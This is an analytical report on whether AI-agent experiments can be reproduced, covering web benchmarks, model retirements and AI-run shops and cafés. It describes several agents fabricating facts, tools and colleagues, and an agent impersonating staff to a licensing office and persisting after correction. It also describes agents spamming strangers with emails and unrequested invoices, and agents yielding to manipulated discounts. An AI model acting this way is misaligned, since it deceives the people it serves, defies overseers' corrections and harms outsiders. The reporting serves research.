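The original team can repeat its own study more easily because it already has the premises, the scaffold and the logs, and it knows about small choices that the published account leaves out. But it often aims to improve the system rather than test the first result. In the second phase of Project Vend, the team introduced a newer model, revised instructions, extra tools and new agent roles all at once, as IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points out. The business did better, but nobody can tell how much each change contributed.

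The team may also have a stake in the answer. Anthropic sells the model that ran the shop. Andon Labs now offers a platform for AI-run companies, which will attract more users if people believe that agents can run companies. Backlund told Observer that a focus on failures hides how capable the agents are, and added, "that's what we want to show". In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) sees no clear purpose for the shop except marketing for Andon Labs. Anthropic's stake in Andon Market is less clear. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) calls the project "Anthropic-backed", whereas Observer attributes the lease and the $100,000 to Andon Labs.

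Andon Labs has disclosed embarrassing results despite these interests. It has described a model that tried to report a supposed hack of its bank account to the FBI, and an agent that ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. It also reported that several models colluded or deceived others in its simulations, and says that Anthropic changed its training in response. Barmann's charge therefore seems too harsh. But strange failures also attract publicity, so disclosing them doesn't guarantee that the team would publish a dull repeat in which the original effect vanished.

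### Which obstacle matters most?

Students have repeated GovSim, a simulation in which agents share a limited resource such as a fishing lake. Its code is public, and running it requires no lease or staff and puts no strangers at risk. New models make its results look dated as quickly as those from a shop, so a fast-moving field doesn't by itself prevent repeats. However, students may get course credit or a first publication from work that would do little for an established researcher.

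The software-engineering papers show that low cost alone is not enough to get a study repeated either. To repeat a simulation, outsiders probably need working code most of all. With shops and cafés, a lack of money or access is likely to stop a team well before it discovers which files are missing. This comparison rests on few cases, and the cheap studies also tend to have public code and no human participants, so it can't cleanly separate the effects of cost, code availability and human participants.

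Pion may provide a better test of whether researchers lack the motive to repeat these studies, because it would remove much of the technical work. In the announcement quoted by Slashdot, Andon Labs presents the platform as a way for outside users to test agents in far more fields than it could cover alone. If researchers gain access and all of them open new kinds of business rather than a second Andon Market, weak rewards for replication will look like a larger part of the explanation, although the cost of a shop lease would still discourage a repeat.

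## What can no longer be restored when a study is repeated later?

A second team may have the money, code and premises to repeat a study but still be unable to recreate the original conditions. Websites, market prices, audiences and models change after a study ends, and nobody can restore some of them. If the new result differs, the team has to work out how much of the difference these changes caused before it concludes anything about the agent.

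### Websites

*WebCanvas* (2024) re-examined 780 tasks from Mind2Web, a 2023 collection of tasks on real websites, and found that 96 of them (12%) no longer applied because the sites had changed. *WebForge* (2026) describes this as a loss of 12% within one year. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) drew 650 tasks from the same collection and classed 47% as invalid or as having an outdated reference route. The 12% and 47% figures use different criteria, so they don't give a rate of decay. A task with an outdated reference route may still be possible by another route.

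Teams that repeat such tests have to repair them first, and the repairs affect the scores. WebVoyager is a widely used set of 643 tasks on 15 live websites. *Fara-7B* (2025), which introduced a small web agent, dropped about 48 of the tasks as impossible and gave another 50 new dates. In *Back to Basics* (2026), Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues left out 48 impossible tasks, 43 on a dictionary site that blocked their browser, and 16 with outdated wording. They also moved the dates in 64 travel tasks forward by three years and replaced the model that graded the answers, which had been retired. One of their agents scored 60.3% on all 643 tasks but 69.2% on the remaining 536, so leaving out tasks was enough to raise its score by almost nine points.

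Other teams made different repairs. According to *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026), the makers of the agent Browser Use excluded 55 tasks as impossible, although many were merely difficult. Skyvern, another agent developer, rewrote tasks to make them easier, for example by accepting a 4.5-star cookie recipe where the original task asked for five stars. Two published WebVoyager scores may therefore come from different sets of tasks.

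A site may also admit one team and block another. Pham-Dinh and colleagues used Online-Mind2Web, Xue and colleagues' set of 300 tasks on 136 live sites. Nine of the sites blocked at least half of the agents' attempts with a bot check or a similar barrier. Such checks became more common as more requests came from one address, so the team waited two minutes between attempts on the same site. A laboratory that ran the same agent faster could be blocked more often. *WebFovea* (2026) reports a test of 100 public tasks in which 16 sites were unreachable from the researchers' network. In 13 of the tasks, the official answer no longer matched the live site or relied on a different definition, so an agent could answer correctly and be marked wrong.

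Saved answers go out of date as well. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 77 everyday tasks, such as finding a backpacking bag for under $75, and checked their claims against the live pages they cited. When the researchers regraded the same saved outputs, the average score fell from 68.98% to 63.01% after 20 days and to 61.42% after 30. Fresh runs of three agents, 30 days apart, showed no systematic decline, so the tasks had apparently not become harder. Details such as prices had changed, and agents that searched again could find the new ones. A team comparing its results with an old study should therefore use the grades from the time of the original run rather than regrade the old outputs against today's web.

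Many of these changes produce no error message. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) repeated 246 recorded sequences of tool calls on the live services that had originally answered them. Of the 938 calls that completed, almost all that no longer matched the recording had worked normally but returned different data. Another 320 calls failed for reasons the researchers could not identify. Outright breakage may therefore have been more common than the completed calls suggest, but the researchers put its rate at 26% at most.

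### The effect of a redesign or an outage

On the live web, researchers can't redesign a site while holding everything else constant. For *TIMEWARP*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) therefore built their own encyclopedia, news site and shop. Each site has six versions that differ in design, code and the steps a visitor must take. Some imitate early web pages with the search box at the bottom, and a more modern one has pop-up advertisements. The content and the 231 tasks stay the same across versions, giving 1,386 task-version combinations, so systematic differences in agents' results between versions must come from the interface.

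The size of the effect depended on the format in which the agent received the page. Qwen-3 VL 8B scored between 2.6% and 21.4% across the six versions when it worked from screenshots with labels on the page's elements. It scored between 19.4% and 27.5% when it received the accessibility tree, a text outline of the page's contents and controls. The human baseline was about 97%.

Training an agent on one version made it more sensitive to version changes. After Ishmam and Marino trained the text model Qwen-3 4B on version 1, it scored 23.0% on that version but 19.1%, 16.5%, 15.2% and 9.7% on versions 2 to 5. The untrained model scored 18.8% on version 5. By contrast, an agent trained on versions 1 to 5 together scored 29.7% on the unseen version 6, compared with 23.0% for the untrained model.

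These models are small, and the sites in a one-year-old study will rarely have changed this much, because the versions here span several eras of web design. Still, a redesign clearly reduces some agents' performance far more than others', so no single correction for changes in the web can suit every agent.

Some changes last only minutes. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) placed a proxy, a program that relays and can alter network traffic, between agents and websites to inject common failures. One was a "network error", which consisted of a ten-second delay and an error page. The table gives the percentage of tasks that agents using GPT-4o completed on three tests.

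| Test | No failure | Server error | Network error | Network error, with a prompt to refresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (self-hosted sites) | 12.4 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 7.1 |
| REAL (replicas of popular sites) | 17.0 | 7.1 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| WebVoyager (live sites) | 42.0 | 30.0 | 2.0 | 41.0 |

Agents often gave up early. On WebArena, the average number of steps fell from 12.6 to about three after a network error. A short instruction to refresh the page after temporary errors restored almost all of the WebVoyager score and part of the WebArena score, but did not help on REAL. In principle, two laboratories could get 2% and 41% from the same model during the same outage because their prompts differed by a few sentences. Kara and colleagues injected the failures themselves, so their results do not show how often a real repeat would encounter them. Replicators still have good reason to log network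 errors and rerun the affected tasks, as the *Fara-7B* team did by starting again in a fresh browser.

### Markets

A later study cannot restore the market conditions of a live trading experiment. If a team repeated Alpha Arena with the same models, prompts and $10,000 accounts, the models would trade at new prices, and a model that did well by holding on to its purchases in a rising market could lose money in a falling one. Adding accounts would not solve this, because a hundred accounts trading during the same two weeks would show how much the agent's decisions vary but would all face the same market. For a claim about profits in general, they would provide close to a single observation.

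Researchers can save market prices and backtest a new agent on them, but the saved prices don't include the effect of the agent's own orders. Suppose sellers offer 100 shares at $10.00 and another 400 at $10.20. An agent that buys 500 shares pays an average of $10.16, but a simple backtest might price all 500 at the last recorded price of $10.00. In a live market, other traders may also notice the purchase and raise their prices, a reaction that the saved data can't show because the order was never placed.

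Trades from a $10,000 account probably have little effect on the price of a heavily traded cryptocurrency. The effect grows with larger accounts, rarely traded assets, and many copies of an agent buying or selling at the same moment. If a report of high profits leads thousands of readers to run the same agent, the profits might disappear in a repeat even though the original report was accurate.

### Audiences and the news

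Andon Labs' radio stations depended on the news and the listeners. According to The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months*, models from the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok families each ran one station. All four started with the same prompt, $20 and full control over music, programming, finances and contact with listeners, and had to find their own sponsors.

The station run by Claude Haiku 4.5 became preoccupied with an ICE (US immigration enforcement) shooting in Minneapolis. The agent named the victim on air, condemned the White House and spent the rest of its budget on protest songs. Andon Labs called the fixation on this event "probably arbitrary" and thought different news would have led to the same radicalisation over another cause.

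This explanation is plausible, but a single station can't confirm it. It claims both that the model tends to turn activist when it broadcasts for months and that the news merely supplies a cause for it to take up. GPT's station offers some evidence that the news alone was not enough, because it mentioned real political entities only 1.3 times a day on average during the same months. But each model was started only once, so chance could also explain why one station became political and another did not.

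Starting several Claude Haiku 4.5 stations in different weeks would test Andon Labs' claim. If most became activist, each over a different story, Andon Labs would be right. If only one did, the original station was probably unusual. Either way, the Minneapolis shooting would probably not dominate again. A second team could feed a new station the old news, but listeners would respond differently to events from months or years ago, and the station's contact with listeners was part of the experiment.

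The setup also changed during the original six months. When the Claude agent tried to quit, Andon Labs sent automated messages of encouragement, which the agent treated as orders from an authority and defied. In April, the company switched the station from Haiku to Opus 4.7, after which the station was apparently more stable. The news and the audience also changed that spring, so a station that kept Haiku would have shown whether the new model caused the improvement. Andon Labs later moved all the stations to the scaffold it uses for its shop and café.

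Publicity also changes the audience. On the forum Hacker News, in *We let AIs run radio stations*, lukaspetersson, who introduced himself as Lukas from Andon Labs, called the agents' revenue terrible and told readers they could try to strike a sponsorship deal with them. The stations' only completed deal was worth $45, according to The Decoder. Any sponsor who came forward after the forum post might have been a curious reader rather than a business that wanted advertising, so later revenue would be a weaker measure of how well an agent sells.

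Experiments with AI-run shops have the same difficulty. Customers who have read that an AI shopkeeper gives discounts when pressed may press harder, which could raise the discount rate even if the agent behaves as before. A second team can ask customers what they have heard, or open its shop where few people follow AI news, but it cannot recreate the public as it was before the first report.

### Models that change or disappear

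Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model used in the first phase of Project Vend, in February 2026. An outside team could set up an office fridge, find willing customers and build an equivalent scaffold, but it could no longer get the original model through the usual route. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) lists the retirement dates of widely used models, taken mostly from the developers' own pages in July 2026.

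| Model | Retirement date |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 28 October 2025 |
| Claude Opus 3 | 5 January 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19 February 2026 |
| Grok 3 | 15 May 2026 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20 October 2026 (scheduled) |
| GPT-4 | 23 October 2026 (scheduled) |
| GPT-5 | 11 December 2026 (scheduled) |

Developers can change scheduled retirement dates. If the date for GPT-5 holds, the model will have been available for about 16 months, about as long as Claude Sonnet 3.5 was. Andon Market has a three-year lease, so a second shop on the same terms could not use one such model for the whole lease.

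Wolfrath and colleagues also counted 8,931 mentions of specific models in the abstracts of biomedical papers. For 41.6% of these mentions, the model had already been retired when the paper appeared or had a retirement date within two years of it. The rate may differ for papers on agents, but they often rely on the same commercial models.

Some models disappear much sooner. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that a month after its measurements, the hosting service had withdrawn four of the eight models it used. Ten of the 15 models originally named were gone. One withdrawn model was a version of Gemma 3, whose weights (the numbers that define a trained model) are public. Ishmam and Marino ran a Gemma 3 model of the same size on their own machines. Only the hosted version had disappeared, so a replicator could probably get close to the original results elsewhere.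 The developer of a closed model may keep a copy of the weights after retiring it, but outsiders can use that copy only if the developer lets them.

A model can also change while its name stays the same. Wolfrath and colleagues warn that developers may silently update a model's weights, redirect requests elsewhere or alter its behaviour through undisclosed further training. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) adds that some closed services adapt to a user's past interactions, and that researchers cannot assume that a new version will behave much like the old one. In a study that lasts months, such an update could be mistaken for the agent learning or breaking down. A team can guard against this by giving the model the same test questions every week. Answers vary by chance, so the team would have to look for a shift in the distribution of answers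 rather than a single changed reply.

### What later models may have read

A model trained after a famous experiment may have accounts of it in its training data. Project Vend received wide press coverage, so later models' training data probably includes descriptions of the shopkeeper's giveaways and discounts. A new model running a similar shop might avoid those mistakes because it recognises the situation, or it might imitate the shopkeeper described in the coverage. An agent with web access could also find the reports during the run, even if its training data ended before they appeared.

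How much this matters in practice is uncertain. The improvement from one phase of Project Vend to the next does not settle the question, because much else in the setup also changed. Comparing models trained before and after the publication date has a similar weakness, since newer models differ in many other ways.

An open-weight model would allow a cleaner test of whether reading about an experiment can change an agent's behaviour. Researchers could train one copy on reports about Project Vend and another on the same amount of text about ordinary shops, then have both run several simulated shops. A difference between the copies would show that it can, although a larger commercial model might react differently. An easier check is to disguise the experiment by changing the agent's name, the goods and the wording of the prompt. If the behaviour changes considerably, the agent may have recognised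 the original experiment, but the new wording could also be the cause.

### Records and anchor models

A dated snapshot identifies which model a study used, and Wolfrath and colleagues want journals to require the snapshot's exact name. But developers retire snapshots too, so knowing the name does not ensure that the study can be rerun later.

Saved outputs can remain usable after a model is no longer available. The researchers who lost four of their eight models could still repeat several of their analyses because they had kept 293 raw outputs. They write that half their paper would have been unfalsifiable if they had kept only summary tables. *WebFovea* recommends saving a timestamped screenshot for each reference answer, so that later teams can tell an outdated answer from one that was always wrong. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), which introduces the live-web test KNOWS, promises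 to check the web pages behind its answers periodically, log every change to a task and archive each earlier version. The archive will preserve the old tasks and scoring programs, but not the websites on which agents originally attempted the tasks.

Recorded traffic can preserve some of those sites. A proxy like the one in *WAREX* could save every page that an agent received, and a later team could serve the same pages to a new agent. But if the new agent does something the first one did not, such as following a different link, there is no recorded page to serve. Xue and colleagues describe a similar limit in the original Mind2Web, where cached pages confine agents to the recorded route. Recordings are therefore better for checking what happened in the original run than for testing an agent that makes its own choices.

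An anchor model is one that researchers run alongside the model they are mainly studying and expect to remain available for years. Open-weight models work well because teams can keep their own copies. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) calls for studies that use commercial models to include at least one open baseline and to report the access date and the version of the API (the interface through which programs use a model). Angermeir and colleagues also suggest comparing with open models to cope with model withdrawals. If the anchor's score falls when a later team reruns it, the environment has probably become harder.

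An anchor must be good enough at the task for such a change to affect its score. On *TIMEWARP*, the untrained Llama-3.1 8B scored 1% or less on every version of the sites when it worked from the accessibility tree. Scores that low show little about whether a site has become harder to use.

### A concurrent control, worked through

*RMSWeb* (2026), which describes a method for training web agents, tests all its models within the same period because scores on live sites can change as the sites change. A team repeating an older study can likewise run the original model alongside the new one.

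Suppose that an agent completed 40% of its tasks last year. A second team reruns the old model today with the same scaffold and gets 30%, while a new model gets 60%. The headline improvement of 20 points then splits into two parts:

60 − 40 = (60 − 30) + (30 − 40) = 30 − 10.

The new model is 30 points better under today's conditions, and changes in the environment have lowered the old model's score by 10 points. Without the rerun, a reader would probably estimate the improvement at only 20 points.

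Chance affects both parts. If each score comes from 100 independent tasks, the 95% interval for the difference between models is about 17 to 43 points. The interval for the environment's effect is −23 to +3 points, so the environment may not have changed. Estimating that effect to within five points would take roughly 690 tasks per score, or fewer if the team uses the same tasks each time and compares results task by task.

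The calculation also assumes that the old model's two scores differ only because time has passed. If the second team uses a different grader or a faster network, the −10 includes the effects of those changes too. The calculation further assumes that the two models don't interfere with each other. Two agents that visit the same sites from one IP address might trigger more bot checks, and two trading agents might bid against each other.

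Describing the 30 points as the model's contribution also assumes that its advantage would have been the same on last year's sites, but the points measure it only on today's. *TIMEWARP* shows the problem because Ishmam and Marino could run both agents in both environments. If version 1 of the sites stands for last year and version 5 for today, the scores of Qwen-3 4B are as follows.

| Agent | Version 1 | Version 5 | Change |
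|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 22.0% | 18.8% | −3.2 |
| Trained on version 1 | 23.0% | 9.7% | −13.3 |
| Advantage of the trained agent | +1.0 | −9.1 | |

A team that tested both agents only on version 5 would be right to conclude that the trained one was worse there, but wrong to conclude that it had been nine points worse on the original sites, where it was about as good or slightly better. In the invented example, the missing number is the new model's score on last year's web, which nobody can now measure. If the model would have scored 70%, the change in the web lowered both models' scores by 10 points and the split holds for both years. If it would have scored 60%, the change did not lower the new model's score, and its advantage last year was only 20 points.

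If the old model is no longer available, the team cannot even compare the two models in today's environment. It knows only that the old model scored 40% last year and the new one scores 60% today. The new model is 20 points better if the environment has not changed, 30 points better if the old model would now score 30%, and 5 points worse if the sites have become so much easier that the old model would now score 65%.

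An anchor model, run in both the original study and the repeat, can narrow the range of estimates. Suppose the old model scored 40% last year and can no longer be run, and the new model scores 60% today. An open-weight anchor scored 25% last year and scores 20% today. If the old model would also have lost five points, it would now score 35%, and the new model's advantage would be 25 points. If it would have lost a fifth of its score, as the anchor did, it would now score 32%, and the advantage would be 28 points. But if the old model was more sensitive to the changes than the anchor and would now score 30%, the true advantage is 30 points and both estimates are too low.

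Teams can avoid some of this guesswork by acting before a model retires, since developers often announce the date in advance. For example, before December 2026 a team could run its GPT-5 agent alongside one that uses a newer model, and later compare the newer model with its successor. If the newer model beats GPT-5 by 12 points and the successor beats the newer model by 18, the estimated gap between GPT-5 and the successor is 30 points. Each comparison adds chance error, and the sum again assumes that the first gap would have stayed the same.

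## Have the findings of AI-run shops and businesses been reproduced?

None of the AI-run shops seems to have had a concurrent control. Each later shop differs from the first in its model, tools or customers, and usually in several of these, so it is easier to establish that a fault came back than to explain why it did or didn't.

### The first month of Project Vend

Claudius, built on Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran the first shop for about a month in early 2025. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. Anthropic's *Project Vend* includes part of the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives), with an instruction to make a profit and a warning that Claudius would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack, an office messaging service. Andon Labs employees restocked the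 shop for an hourly fee. The customers and the money were real, but the employees also played the wholesaler without Claudius knowing, and Claudius's email tool could not send real emails.

The business lost money. Its biggest loss came when Claudius bought many of the metal cubes that had become an office fad and priced them below cost. Claudius also passed up an easy profit when a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, saying only that it would keep the request in mind. It gave in to requests for discounts and free goods, and offered Anthropic employees 25% off although they made up nearly all its customers. It also invented facts, and for a time told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist.

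On 31 March, Claudius reported a conversation about restocking with "Sarah" from Andon Labs, who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the fictional home of the Simpsons. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. After employees objected, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then noticed that it was April Fool's Day, recorded a meeting with security that never took place, and cited that meeting to explain its behaviour as a prank. After that it went back to normal.

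Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode, but it mentions that Claudius had discovered that parts of the setup were deceptive. For example, its messages went through Slack, though it had been told they were emails. A second team that told its agent the truth about the setup might never see anything similar.

### New models, tools and colleagues

The follow-up account, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), describes a more successful business. Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5 replaced the original model. Claudius got software for tracking customers and orders, a web browser, payment links that let it collect money before ordering, and an inventory system that always showed what it had paid for each item. New instructions made it check prices and delivery times before answering a request. A second agent, Seymour Cash, became chief executive, and a third, Clothius, designed and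 sold merchandise. Weeks with a loss became rare as the phase went on.

Claudius still gave in to pressure, but in different ways. After Seymour Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour Cash denied over a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many, which implies more than 800 approvals. These are counts, not dollar amounts, so they don't show whether customers got less out of the shop overall. Anthropic suspects that the business made money despite its chief executive, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots.

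The agents also failed to check facts. One employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the organisation had voted for a particular name for the chief executive. Claudius then announced that another employee, Mihir, had been elected to run the business, and the human overseers had to step in. The agents were also ready to sign a contract for onions at a fixed future price until someone told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts.

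While this phase was under way, Andon Labs published its own figures in *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which covers seven vending machines in the offices of several AI and AI-adjacent companies, with six models, more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales. No agent had made a meaningful profit, although Andon Labs regularly intervened. One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, launched a "Happy Hour" in which everything cost $1. It accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck at that price and sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. It later asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled orders from the promotion. Without such interventions, the losses would presumably have been larger.

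The report also describes fabrications by models from another developer, OpenAI. An agent using GPT-5 falsely claimed to have a tool that filled an Amazon shopping cart. When an Andon Labs founder challenged it, the agent maintained the claim and gave the tool's name and a list of its inputs. An agent using gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model, made up a four-person pricing team and, on another occasion, a safety inspection. Andon Labs says that in practically every deception it found, the agent made something up to please a customer.

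This report and Anthropic's second account almost certainly describe some of the same machines, so counting them as two separate confirmations would be a mistake. Some of the agents in the report trade as "Vendings and Stuff", the name Claudius chose for its business, and one deployment has a chief executive agent that often talks of building an "empire", as Seymour Cash did. The timing is also consistent, since the August report came before much of the improvement that Anthropic described in December.

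### The machine at the Wall Street Journal

By late 2025 Anthropic's employees were losing interest in tricking Claudius, so Anthropic gave the Wall Street Journal's newsroom a machine and let reporters test the setups from both phases. The Journal reported, in an article republished by To Vima, that the business started in mid-November and was bankrupt three weeks later. Claudius began with $1,000, according to Futurism, and a second agent again served as chief executive.

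In a passage that NextDraft's *Bottom of the News* quotes, the Journal reports that Claudius gave the reporters almost all its stock within days, including a PlayStation 5 that someone had talked it into buying for marketing, and also ordered a live fish. FlowingData's *AI vending machine gets tested* (2025) quotes another passage, in which the Journal's director of data journalism told Claudius that it was breaking a company rule he had made up. He demanded that it stop charging, and Claudius set every price to zero.

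Accounts of the size of the loss differ. The Journal's headline, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025), puts it at hundreds of dollars. Toohey (2025), in *AI vending machine lost $1,000 to social engineering*, says the machine ended more than $1,000 in the red. The business failed by either figure, and the difference could come from how each account treats the starting money or unsold goods.

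The newspaper's test is the best repeat of the discount finding so far. The first result might have depended on Anthropic's staff, who know how language models behave and enjoy provoking them, but the journalists were at least as successful at getting discounts. However, they were trying to make the machine fail, so their success is evidence about hostile customers and can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary customer would get a discount.

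According to Blockworks' *The theory and practice of AI companies*, Anthropic suggested that Claudius may have broken down because its context window, the amount of text a model can process at once, had filled up. In its account of the second phase, though, Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful caused many of the problems. These explanations lead to different predictions about what would happen if an operator cleared the history every few days. If the full context window was the cause, the agent should give away less to the same customers. If helpfulness was the cause, clearing the history should make little difference and might even make matters worse, because the agent would forget who had tricked it before.

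### A shop and a café with rent to pay

Four months after the Journal's story, Andon Labs opened Andon Market. In its launch post, quoted in FeedBagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*, the company wrote that "running vending machines is too easy for them now". The results from the newsroom machine suggest that this is true only when customers act in good faith.

Luna, the shop's agent, ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the shop opened. The shop was down about $13,000 in its first weeks, according to a Bloomberg report cited in bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*. Luna calculated that the shop needed sales of about $500 a day to break even, but Luna's estimate of monthly revenue, which Observer reported, works out to $200 to $270 a day. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that less than two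 weeks after the opening, Luna predicted the shop would be profitable within three months, but the founders said this was unlikely.

This loss has different causes from the first one. Claudius had no rent or wages to pay and lost money because of the prices it set. Luna has to cover a commercial lease and two full-time employees, and many new shops with human managers also lose money in their first months. Finding out how much of the loss Luna caused would require comparing Andon Market with a similar new shop run by a human.

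Luna's mistakes with stock and facts are more informative. Resident's *When AI Runs a Store and Reality Rewrites the Rules* (2026) lists repeated over-ordering of candles, missing price tags and scheduling errors. Luna also told callers that it had ordered tea from a vendor, although the shop does not sell tea. This closely resembles Claudius's invented payment account, because both agents confidently described a business arrangement that did not exist.

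Andon Labs opened its café in Stockholm in the same month. In *Andon Labs deploys AI agent to autonomously run a café in Stockholm*, lukaspetersson wrote that the company wanted to move the experiment to Europe, "add European bureaucracy" and see what happened. The café's agent, Mona, ran on Google's Gemini. Early coverage was favourable. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reported sales of 44,000 Swedish kronor, about $4,660, in two weeks. One customer had paid $952 for 300 prepaid coffees to give away, and a startup had paid $317 to have a pastry named after it. If the sales total includes both deals, they made up over a quarter of it, and Mona could not count on similar deals every two weeks.

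Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026), based on Associated Press coverage, gives a different impression. It reports that the café had sold more than $5,700 worth of goods since mid-April but had less than $5,000 of its budget left. PC Gamer's *Google AI bot put in charge of Swedish coffee shop* puts the original budget at over $21,000, so more than $16,000 had gone. The two reports do not contradict each other, because one gives sales figures and the other cash. The fall in cash also does not prove that the café was losing money on its daily trade. One of Mona's first tasks was a $13,000 deposit, which would explain most of the drop if it came out of the same budget.

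The ordering problems are better documented than the finances. Mona ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 gloves and four first-aid kits for a tiny café. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, recounts that it bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes because fresh ones spoiled too fast, but the canned ones were no use in the café's sandwiches. The baristas put the oddest purchases on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame. Mona also placed ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours, wasting $106 on delivery fees. It missed its main wholesaler's deadlines five times, and on some days it failed to order bread, so the café had no sandwiches.

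The same agent bought too much of some things and too little of others, so "over-ordering" is too narrow a name for the problem. Both errors could come from misjudging how fast the café used its supplies. Claudius managed its stock levels reasonably well in the first phase of Project Vend, but its prompt included how many of each product the machine and the storeroom could hold and an instruction not to order much more. If Luna and Mona had no such limit, that instruction might explain why only they over-ordered.

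### The Bottleneck Labs studies

Bottleneck Labs ran two studies that, unlike the shops, do not appear to have involved Andon Labs. The first, *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, is the 24-hour trial with an existing iPhone app that brought in no new revenue. Its title gives the loss as $447, but the agent's balance fell by only $99.50. The rest presumably includes the cost of running the model, which Bottleneck Labs counted as a loss in its second study. The $99.50 matches the price of a campaign in which the agent hired 50 testers to raise its user count and encouraged them to pay for the app. The agent also emailed existing testers repeatedly and changed the app's price six times in the last 12 hours, ending at zero.

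Technical faults in the setup may have contributed to the lack of revenue. The bank's system for issuing payment cards was broken, errors kept the agent from buying advertisements on Apple's and Meta's platforms, and a crash froze the computer for three hours, an eighth of the run.

Bottleneck Labs says in *7 AI models ran real businesses* (September 2026) that it repeated the experiment with seven models, but it followed the original less closely than that suggests.

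| Feature | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT 5.6 Sol | Seven, including GPT 5.6 Sol |
| Time | 24 hours | 72 hours |
| Money | $350 | $300 per model |
| Business at the start | An iPhone app with 61 users | None |
| Prompt | Grow this business | Make as much money as possible |
| New revenue | $0 | $0 |

The agents in the second study also had new email and payment accounts and a browser designed to get past bot checks. Together, they attracted 11 genuine visitors and no users, and the only money they received was $5 that Grok 4.5 paid itself. Because better access did not produce sales, the faults in the first study's setup are a less convincing explanation for its result.

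Some of the misconduct resembled that in the first study. The seven agents sent 2,797 emails. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 addresses of job seekers from the forum Hacker News and advertised a résumé service to them so often that one recipient started a public thread to complain. When Qwen 3.8 reached the limits on its email accounts, it turned to sending invoices, which the payment company would deliver by email. It sent strangers 50 invoices totalling $12,350 for work they had not requested. Grok sent invoices for another $81. In the first study, GPT 5.6 Sol had paid for new testers and spammed the app's existing ones. This time, it at first sent only 20 messages offering to repair web pages. One run in each setting cannot show whether the new task made it more restrained.

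The seven accounts started with $2,100 in total, or $300 per model, so each model seems to have had one run. If every run had the same chance *p* of earning something, seven failures would be compatible with any *p* up to about 35%, because (1 − 0.35)^7 is about 0.05. But Bottleneck Labs stopped the Qwen and Grok runs when it discovered the spam, and it cancelled all the invoices. With only the other five runs, the upper limit rises to 45%. Most of the agents also chose to sleep for most of the 72 hours, one of them for over 40 hours without a break, so they worked for far less time than the runs lasted.

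The lack of revenue at seven businesses is poor evidence that agents cannot run a business, because few people could start one from nothing with $300 and have paying customers three days later. Giving a group of people the same money and time would provide the missing comparison. Bottleneck Labs published complete traces, so outsiders can at least check what the agents did.

### The findings, site by site

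The table follows four findings through the sites. "Not reported" leaves open whether the behaviour occurred.

| Site | Loss | Yielding to pressure | Invented facts | Over-ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, phase one | Seen | Seen | Seen | Absent |
| Project Vend, phase two | Seen again early, mostly absent later | Seen again | Not reported | Not reported |
| Andon Labs' office machines (overlaps with phase two) | No meaningful profit | Seen again | Seen again | Not reported |
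| Wall Street Journal machine | Seen again | Seen again | Not reported | Not reported |
| Andon Market | Seen again | Not reported | Seen again | Seen |
| Stockholm café | Probably seen again | Not reported | Not reported | Seen again |
| Bottleneck Labs, both studies | Seen again | Not reported | Not reported | No stock to order |

A few cases fall just outside these categories. Mona posed as an Andon Labs employee in emails to the alcohol licensing office because it thought officials would answer a person faster. After Andon Labs told it to stop, PYMNTS reports, it did so again under another colleague's name. Mona's false statements had a purpose, so they are a poor match for Claudius's invented payment account, from which Claudius seems to have gained nothing, and for the identity episode, in which Claudius apparently lost track of what it was. By contrast, when a job applicant remarked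 that the camera was off, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face.

Another recurring weakness, which has received less attention, is that the agents do not stick to decisions or corrections. Claudius abolished its discount codes and brought them back within days, Mona resumed the impersonation after being corrected, and, as Stan reported, Luna forgot the attendance policy it had written. These agents ran on models from two developers. Poor memory would explain all three cases, although Mona may have thought the correction applied only to one colleague's name.

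### Which recurrences are independent?

Andon Labs took part in every shop and café in the table, so whether the findings have been reproduced depends on what each new site changed. The Journal's newsroom had different customers, and the account came from reporters who had no reason to flatter Anthropic or Andon Labs. But the two companies had set up the machine together, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026), and the agent was still a version of Claudius. The newsroom result therefore supports the claim that this agent gives in to determined customers wherever they work, but it does not show that an agent from another laboratory would.

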